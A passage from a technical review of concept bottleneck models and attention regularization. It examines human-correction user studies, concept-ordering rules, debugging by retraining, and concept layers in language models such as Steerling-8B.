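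Some rationales led the model to wrong answers even when intact. For 26% of the questions, the model answered wrongly from the rationale alone. It would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full text, so about 7% of all questions went from right to wrong. These tests changed what the model read, not where its attention went, but they suggest that an attention loss should penalize a missed word more than an extra one. Carton and colleagues trained models to select rationales with losses based on these findings, including one that ignored unhelpful rationales. Accuracy rose by between 0.4% and 3%, depending on the dataset.

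Images show a similar asymmetry. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trained image classifiers so that the attribution in their saliency maps fell inside boxes drawn around the objects. One loss rewarded the share of the attribution inside the box, wherever in the box it fell. Another, the L1 loss, rewarded maps that filled the whole box evenly. When the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, the first loss worked as well as before, but the L1 loss did markedly worse because it pushed the map onto the extra background. A box that is too small would be a problem even for the first loss. If the box cut off a bird's head, for example, the loss would discourage the model from using the head.

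Only some of the training images need boxes. Adding boxes to 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of the attribution inside the box by up to 23 points, and adding them to 10% of the images worked nearly as well as adding them to all. On a version of Waterbirds whose training images all follow the usual pairing of bird and background, boxes on 1% of the images raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. So it may be better to have a few people annotate a small sample carefully than to collect hurried annotations for every image.

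Bad targets can also distort the controls meant to show whether targets matter. In Shrestha and colleagues' control for visual question answering, training on irrelevant image regions came within 0.3% of training on relevant ones, according to *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), an earlier version of their paper. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that the supposedly relevant regions are often wrong. In the GQA dataset, matching objects by location marked an average of 5.4 per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked only 2.6. If more than half of a target is irrelevant, replacing it with an entirely irrelevant one may change little. The objection is reasonable, but Shrestha and colleagues used other datasets and took some of their targets from human attention maps, so the GQA count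 doesn't show how bad their targets were.

Errors in test annotations can also mislead researchers. According to *Sfumato Supervision* (2024), people who outline objects simplify the shapes, misplace the edges and miss some objects. The paper also reports that replacing the original outlines with more careful ones could reverse the ranking of methods. A method may therefore rank first at locating concepts only because it reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

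## Do people correct these models well and decide better with them?

Most evidence that corrections help comes from simulations in which the dataset supplies the true value of any concept. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues object in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that these simulations assume a person who notices whenever a correction is needed and never makes a mistake. Few real users would also take the time to answer 112 questions about one bird.

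### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested bottlenecks with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In one task, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

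The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. One group worked alone, one saw the model's label, and one saw the label and the concepts. The last group could also switch each concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The model labeled eight of each person's ten items correctly. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct.

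| Items | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows, all | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Sparrows, model right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

Anyone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, so the best groups beat the model by only about three points. Every kind of support helped with emails, but only support that included concepts significantly helped with sparrows. In both tasks, the groups that saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the label.

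Ideally, readable concepts would lead people to accept the model's label when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. On emails, concepts helped people overrule wrong labels. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. On sparrows, support significantly changed accuracy only when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time, while the averages in the table imply that unaided participants got roughly 70% of the same birds right. This difference was not significant, but the sparrow results give no sign that concepts protected people from the model's mistakes.

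The corrections themselves were far from perfect. On sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. On emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If the model gets a share e of its concepts wrong, such changes fix more concepts than they spoil only when, for sparrows,

0.33e > 0.05(1 − e)

That requires the model to get more than about 13% of its concepts wrong, and the same calculation gives 29% for emails. People probably made some changes just to see how they would affect the label, and the correct concept values for emails are debatable. When two of the researchers independently annotated the test items, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts.

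Changing concepts was associated with better decisions on birds but not on emails. Participants correctly classified 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, while for emails the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's. But the people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation should have helped with emails too, but extra effort may help more when looking carefully at a photograph can settle the question.

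The bird task was also unusually favorable to corrections. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the annotations by hand. With ordinary class-level labels, participants would sometimes have had to judge a bird's chest that wasn't visible in the photograph.

Seeing the concepts did not increase trust. Participants who used the switches were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model could outperform a novice. An exploratory analysis of the bird data suggests that visible concept errors can make people reject a correct label. As concept errors increased, participants who couldn't change the concepts tended to reject correct labels more often, but those who could change them did not. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from zero.

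### Skin specialists, card players and heat maps

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people trained in dermatology. Each person diagnosed ten skin lesions with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right about seven of them. Participants could adjust every concept with a slider, and half the participants also saw saliency maps.

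Seven of the 12 specialists made 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 of these changed the model's label. The adjusted concepts were generally at least as accurate as the model's own, yet the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the specialists did.

Specialists agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they adjusted no concepts, and with its original label 65.6% of the time when they did. The second figure is close to the model's 70% accuracy, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign that adjusting concepts brought trust into line with the model's reliability. But someone who rejects 30% of a model's answers may be rejecting correct ones, and the specialists may have adjusted concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the model. Those who made adjustments diagnosed 78.6% of the lesions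 correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

A second study had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a deliberately weakened one. Showing concepts along with the advice raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weak one. Letting people change the concepts did not significantly improve their play further. People who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues say this trust was sometimes misplaced. Each group had only 13 people, so these comparisons are rough.

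The evidence on heat maps is weaker still. Specialists who saw saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't, but with six people in each group the difference could easily be chance. In Blackjack, players with maps did better when the model was weak but not when it was accurate. In an earlier image-labeling study that Furby and colleagues describe, people who could choose which parts of an image the model should focus on scored 72.68%, against 73.57% for people who received fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether or not it was right. Furby and colleagues did not train their maps to match human rationales, so their results don't show whether attention regularization would make such maps more useful.

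### Which concepts to correct first

Because people will correct only a few concepts, the order matters. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing it. One picks the concepts the model is least certain about. Another picks those that contribute most to the label, with the contribution of concept i defined as

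sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|

Here ĉᵢ is the concept's score, and the derivative measures how strongly the output for class j responds to it. In the earlier waterbird example, "webbed feet" had a score of 0.3 and a weight of 2, and "flat bill" had a score of 0.9 and a weight of 1. The contributions are 0.6 and 0.9, so this rule selects the bill for a person to check first. The uncertainty rule selects the feet, because 0.3 is closer to 0.5. A concept with a score near zero contributes almost nothing, so the contribution rule ranks it low even if the concept is present and would decide the label.

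Halving the error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the least certain concepts came first. When a person corrected a whole group of concepts at once, such as all the wing colors, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when the least certain groups came first. Ordering corrections by contribution beat random order for single concepts but not for groups.

A third rule estimates how much the label probabilities would change if the concept were present or absent, weighting the two outcomes by their predicted probabilities. It worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin images. For 112 concepts it requires 226 runs of the label predictor, but these take little time compared with an expert's work. Even with every SkinCon concept corrected, the error stayed at about 29%, so the concepts must leave out much of what determines the diagnosis. The specialists in Furby and colleagues'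 study used a model trained on the same dataset, which may be another reason better concepts didn't lead to better diagnoses.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine these considerations in one score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence on the label − γ × cost of asking

They tune the three weights on validation data. On chest x-rays, they set the cost at 1 for concepts almost anyone could identify, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for the hardest. On CUB, uncertainty and influence together worked better than either alone. The abstract reports gains of 5–10% over competing methods after five questions, and the results section reports 20–25% over asking in a fixed order.

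These results all come from simulated answers, and the most useful questions in simulation may be poor ones to put to a person. For one bird, Chauhan and colleagues' method selected questions about the color under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The simulation could take the answers from the dataset's labels, which describe the species, but a birdwatcher could not answer from the photograph. The model is uncertain partly because evidence is missing from the photograph, and a person looking at it cannot see that evidence either.

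Marking a hidden feature as absent is worse than skipping it. Shin and colleagues started with photographs for which the model had every concept right, then set the concepts that weren't visible to "absent", a common practice in these experiments. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A user interface should therefore offer a "can't tell" option that leaves the model's score unchanged.

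### When corrections are wrong

A model that responds strongly to corrections also responds strongly to mistaken ones. Ordinary concept embedding models tolerate a few wrong corrections, but *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) reports that the intervention-aware version's accuracy drops drastically after a handful of deliberately wrong ones. The drop is worse when the model selects which concepts to have corrected. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also finds that models that gain more from correct interventions lose more from incorrect ones.

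Honest mistakes also harm predictions. Collins and colleagues fed the probabilities that their 89 crowdworkers had given for bird attributes into concept embedding models. Some answers corrected a wrong classification, and others made a right one wrong. Training on uncertain concept labels reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Accuracy could also change dramatically depending on the probability the researchers assigned to an answer such as "probably".

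Even accurate corrections can make a model's predictions worse if the person makes only some of them. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) uses CUB to examine a training method meant to prevent this. The method reduced the share of harmful correction sequences by about 40 percentage points, but models trained with it gave the right label slightly less probability before, during and after correction.

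Pugnana and colleagues instead train the model to decide when to ask. Their loss counts each mistake as 1, whoever makes it, and adds a cost λ for every question. The best policy is therefore to ask only when

P(model wrong) > λ + P(person wrong)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about "webbed feet" and asking a person adds a penalty of 0.05. The model should ask someone who is right 80% of the time, because their 20% chance of error plus the penalty is 0.25, which is less than 0.30. It should not ask someone who is right only 60% of the time. To learn when to ask, the model needs examples of people's answers during training. When Pugnana and colleagues simulated a perfect expert and set the penalty below 0.05, the model reached perfect accuracy by leaving every final decision to the expert.

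### Correcting the whole model

Correcting a single prediction doesn't change the model, so a network that relies on water will make the same mistake on the next photograph. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a way to correct the model itself. The user reviews the learned concepts and marks those that shouldn't matter, such as "beach" or "forest" for classifying birds. The model drops these concepts, and a procedure called CBDebug retrains it on rebalanced data.

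CBDebug first records how strongly each removed concept is active in every training image. It then makes a copy of these records with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between background and bird. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a given pair of concept scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, and each image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 95% of each kind appear against their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original data but 25% of the shuffled copy, so their η is about 0.91 and their weight is 10. Waterbirds on water fall from 47.5% to 25%, so their weight is about 0.53. With these weights, the rare images count as much in total as the common ones. CBDebug also adds a removed concept to some of the low-weight images, for instance by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water,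 and keeps their labels.

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts. They worked with a post-hoc bottleneck, whose concepts are words, and with PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift. In MetaShift, the model tells cats from dogs, and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

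| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removing concepts without retraining made the post-hoc bottleneck much worse, probably because it used only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied too little on the relevant ones. After ordinary retraining, the model used the same shortcut through different concepts. In one example, the original model identified waterbirds partly by "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and the retrained one used "sea" and "water" instead. With CBDebug, the model's five main concepts for waterbirds all described the bird, including "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak".

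The largest gain, 26 points, is the least certain because results varied widely between sessions (a standard deviation of 16 points). The starting model was very weak, and its final accuracy on the worst group, 51.9%, is still below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network reached. Reweighting without the altered images reached 55.6%, slightly better than the 51.9%.

The users also had an easier job than most experts would, because the researchers had put likely shortcuts into the list of words and tested on datasets with known shortcuts. Even so, pairs of users who reviewed the same post-hoc model agreed on only 51.4% of their choices for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. They agreed much more about PIP-Net's image patches (97.9% and 82.4%).

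Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the people marking the words with GPT-3.5. Worst-group accuracy with GPT-3.5 reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, so these experiments don't show that human judgment was essential. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the automated procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

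## Do the methods work in language models?

A bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, while a language model writing text chooses each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, from about 128,000 options in Meta's Llama 3. Each choice can depend on grammar, facts, tone and anything in the preceding text. Nobody can write a complete list of the concepts the model needs, and a model limited to a short list could hardly form a sentence.

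*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) starts by sorting texts into a few classes, which avoids most of these problems, and then moves on to generating text.

### Concept scores without annotators

Their classifier resembles the label-free bottlenecks for images. They gave ChatGPT a few typical features of each class and asked for more. For world news, the features they gave included political stunts by governments and words related to war. This produced 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets: film reviews (SST2), customer reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia).

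A sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, then scores the concepts. The score of concept cⱼ for text x is the dot product of their vectors:

sⱼ = E(cⱼ) · E(x)

Scoring Yelp's 560,000 training reviews took 1.6 hours. Using a version of Llama 3 to label the concepts instead took 8.1 hours for 1,000 reviews.

The raw scores are unreliable, so a correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT suggested the concept for a class other than the text's own. Suppose a customer praises the lobster and complains about the price, but gives a good rating overall. The raw scores might be 0.6 for "amazing flavors" and 0.5 for "overpriced". The correction changes the second score to zero because ChatGPT suggested "overpriced" for negative reviews, even though this review does make that complaint.

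The researchers train the language model and its concept layer to match the corrected scores, then train a sparse linear layer to predict the class. They set negative activations to zero before this last step, because a negative value for "overpriced" could mean that the food was cheap or that the review didn't mention the price. The table shows percent accuracy with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the language model.

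| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, raw scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With corrected scores, the bottleneck was about as accurate as the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to better concept scores, but the correction also makes those scores depend on the class label, much as CUB's class-level concept labels depend on the bird's species. A model can match the corrected scores by classifying a review as negative and then activating the negative concepts.

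One of their own experiments fits this interpretation. When they switched off the "overpriced" neuron in the Yelp model, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as clearly complaining about high prices. In the other 564, the neuron had determined the label even though the review didn't clearly complain about prices.

Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a version of two earlier designs that had concept labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. On film reviews, the two methods both scored 3.47. The texts that most activated the neuron named "clever and unexpected humor" included a complaint about a film in which elbows in the face are meant to be funny, so the neuron seems to respond to humor in general.

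When workers also compared the two models' explanations of the same predictions, they preferred the new model's in 50% of cases and the other's in about 29%. The paper presents both ratings as tests of faithfulness, but workers' preferences measure plausibility. Switching off a neuron is better evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the prediction depends on that neuron.

AnyBottle, the bottom-up method by Stammer and colleagues, does not need this correction. It was less accurate on AG News, but it used fewer than half as many concepts and left the underlying language model unchanged.

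### Named and unnamed neurons in a text generator

For generation, Sun and colleagues put a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. Both feed a linear layer that computes the logit of every possible next token v:

logit_v = Σⱼ W_vj aⱼ + Σₘ U_vm bₘ

Here aⱼ and bₘ are the activations of the named and unnamed neurons, and W and U are their weights. The training loss combines errors in predicting the text's concept with errors in predicting the next token. With only these losses, the unnamed neurons could encode the named concepts too, like a side channel in an image model. They could then raise the probability of "quarterback" without the "sports" neuron.

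To prevent this, a linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, while those neurons learn to make its guesses uninformative. They do so by minimizing

Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept k. With four news topics, a confident guess of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gives a loss of −0.17, and equal probabilities give −1.39, so training favors the equal ones. The researchers discard the classifier afterwards. Because it is linear, it may miss information that the unnamed neurons encode in a more complicated way.

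In the main experiments, which used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the concepts were the datasets' class labels, so the model had between two and 14 named concepts. Nearly all its other information about language had to pass through the unnamed neurons. On AG News, the most active concept neuron matched the article's topic 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.9% for an ordinary Llama 3 fine-tuned to classify.

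To test steering, the researchers set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to zero, generated texts from an empty prompt and used a classifier to check whether each text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the generated text is to the original Llama 3. A perplexity of 13 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

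| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steering success, with adversarial classifier | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering success, without it | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Perplexity, with adversarial classifier | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversarial classifier made steering much more reliable. Without it, the results were still two to three times the chance level (52% with four topics and 21% with 14 categories), although the paper describes them as close to random.

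Sun and colleagues consider the text similar in quality to the ordinary model's, because text that isn't fluent can have a perplexity of around 500. Still, perplexity on Yelp doubled. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, steering succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, and perplexity was higher than the ordinary model's on all four datasets (78.9 against 31.3 on film reviews). These experiments measured only concept detection, steering and fluency, so they don't show how the concept layer affects a model's knowledge or reasoning.

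The researchers also built a chatbot with two neurons for detecting harmless and harmful requests and two for making the reply benign or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91.4% of the time. Because detection and reply depend on different neurons, detecting a harmful request doesn't guarantee a safe reply.

### Steerling-8B

The largest language model with a layer of human-named concepts appears to be the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but Sun and colleagues added the layer after the model had been trained. The largest one trained with such a layer from the start appears to be Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Guide Labs reports in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model has 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 named concepts, and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

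Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe an earlier version of the design. After the last transformer layer, the model computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept. It multiplies each activation by that concept's vector and adds up the results:

h̄ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ

The first sum covers the named concepts, and the second covers the unnamed ones. Each token's logit is the dot product of h̄ with that token's vector, so each concept's contribution to the logit can be calculated exactly. Suppose "medical" has an activation of 0.9, and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "dose" is 2. Then "medical" adds 1.8 to the logit of "dose". If an unnamed concept adds 1.5, the total is 3.3, and setting "medical" to zero leaves 1.5.

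The training labels record which concepts occur in a passage but not where. The model gives each token t a probability pₜ for the concept, and the probability for the whole passage is

P = 1 − Πₜ (1 − pₜ)

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, P is 0.64. A single token with a probability of 0.99 would satisfy the label, even if it were a comma. The loss therefore doesn't ensure that the concept activates on the words a person would cite as evidence for it.

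Another loss discourages correlation between the named and unnamed parts. A third trains the unnamed part to equal the original internal vector h minus the correct named part. If the model predicted the named concepts perfectly and also met this target, the two parts would add up to h. The module would then pass on everything the transformer had computed, so it would act more as a way of dividing h into pieces, some of them named, than as a bottleneck.

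This may explain why the module reduces accuracy so little. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without it, in two families. One predicted the next token, and the other used diffusion, learning to fill in masked tokens. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with and without the module, and the gap, which Ismail and colleagues call a "fixed tax", stayed small as the models grew.

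About 100,000 of the released model's concepts, or three quarters of them, had no name during training. The model also has a residual, an extra path for whatever the concepts miss. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to token predictions on held-out text, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% covers named and unnamed concepts together. If most of it came from the unnamed ones, people could understand only a small part of each prediction through the concepts they had chosen.

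People can understand some of the unnamed concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of them, including one for British spelling and one for "you" in six languages. Someone still has to check that the names given to these concepts fit, as with AnyBottle's patterns.

Steerling-8B did better on average than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on seven benchmarks, despite using less computation in training. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so measuring how much the concept module reduces performance at full size would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it. All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, the model's developer. It released the model without the training code, so outsiders can examine the model but can't easily train the version needed for comparison.

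A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This overstates the problem at the final step, where the token logits are sums of contributions from the concepts and the residual, so removing an active concept changes them. The objection is more plausible for the earlier layers, which could determine what to write and then activate concepts that produce the right token, including named ones that fit the passage's label.

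### Attention in models that write

A rationale explains one label, but a text generator makes a separate prediction for every token. A 300-token answer would need 300 rationales, and few people could say which earlier words were the reason for an "of" or a "the".

Kamp and colleagues came closest to testing attention regularization in generative language models. They trained Pythia and GPT-Neo with an attention loss and found few consistent gains. However, the models only had to predict labels, so the results don't show how such a loss would affect generated text.

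Information can also bypass a regularized attention map through other heads. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has far more heads than BERT, with 32 in each of its 32 layers, so it computes 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token, or over 300,000 for a 300-token answer.

Even a regularized attention map shows only part of where a head's information comes from, because earlier layers mix information between positions. Suppose a prompt contains a relevant sentence and an irrelevant one, and training makes a late head put all its weight on the relevant one. If an earlier layer built the relevant sentence's vectors from 70% of its own content and 30% of the other sentence's, the late head still gets 30% of its information from the irrelevant sentence, even though its map shows a weight of zero there. Applying the same target to every head would block more of these paths, but it would probably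 damage heads that the model needs for grammar or for keeping track of names.

Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients rather than attention maps to find the prompt words behind a concept, with masked tokens as the baseline. Margeloiu and colleagues applied the same method to bird concepts. It estimates where a concept's evidence came from after the fact. None of the training losses trains the model to draw that evidence from the words a person would use, so the model has named concepts but lacks the second constraint of a hybrid.

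### Rewording, distraction and written reasoning

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Guide Labs reports tests with paraphrased inputs, added irrelevant text or misleading context. Sentence embeddings should give a text and its paraphrase similar concept scores, but the concept layer trained on those scores could still rely on particular words. In one encouraging example, the sentiment neurons stayed neutral when the model read "zero" in a review and became strongly positive once it had read the whole phrase, "zero complaints".

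The chatbot test was easy because the flagged request included the words "kill" and "people". Better tests would be a harmless question about killing a frozen computer program and a harmful request in polite language. The steering tests are also easy in one respect, because they start from an empty prompt, with no earlier text that conflicts with the chosen concept. Suppressing a false claim in a long document would be harder.

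Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. A concept layer doesn't necessarily make this reasoning readable, because information can pass between steps without going through the layer. In Steerling-8B and Sun and colleagues' models, the concept layer comes after all the transformer layers. Every written token passes through it, but when the model writes the next token, its attention uses internal vectors from before the concept layer.

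The named concepts don't show how a model gets from one step to the next. Suppose a model works out when a train arrives if it leaves at 3:40 and takes 85 minutes. The transformer layers add the times, and the concept layer might then show "arithmetic" and "time of day". Those concepts would fit the correct answer, 5:05, and the wrong answer, 4:55, equally well. Changing a concept can still affect later steps, because it can change a word in the text the model uses for those steps.

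*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that predicts concepts in the middle of the network. It compresses groups of neighboring tokens into vectors, predicts the next concept from the preceding ones and uses that prediction to help generate the next tokens. This is closer to reasoning through concepts, but the concepts are codes the model learned rather than features people named. The part that generates text also receives ordinary token vectors, so information can bypass the concepts.

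*Conceptizer* (2026) uses concepts only in its training loss. It has 9,061 of them, each a group of words that can express the same meaning. In one sentence about the sun, an ordinary model gives "safety" and "protection" probabilities of 32% each. Standard training rewards only the word that appears in the text, while the concept loss rewards both. The trained model predicts tokens in the usual way and has no concept layer that a person could read or correct.

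All of these experiments are small next to the leading models of 2026. Researchers commonly estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations for Steerling-8B. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for that model, more than 500 times as many. Developers of the leading models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but training them probably took even more computation.

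Ismail and colleagues found that concepts remained about as easy to detect as their models grew, which is encouraging, but their largest model was tiny compared with leading models. Steerling-8B is also a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Leading models are trained further with rewards for helpful or correct answers. Unless the concept losses continued during that stage, the rewards could change what the concept activations mean, much as the label loss does in a jointly trained bottleneck.
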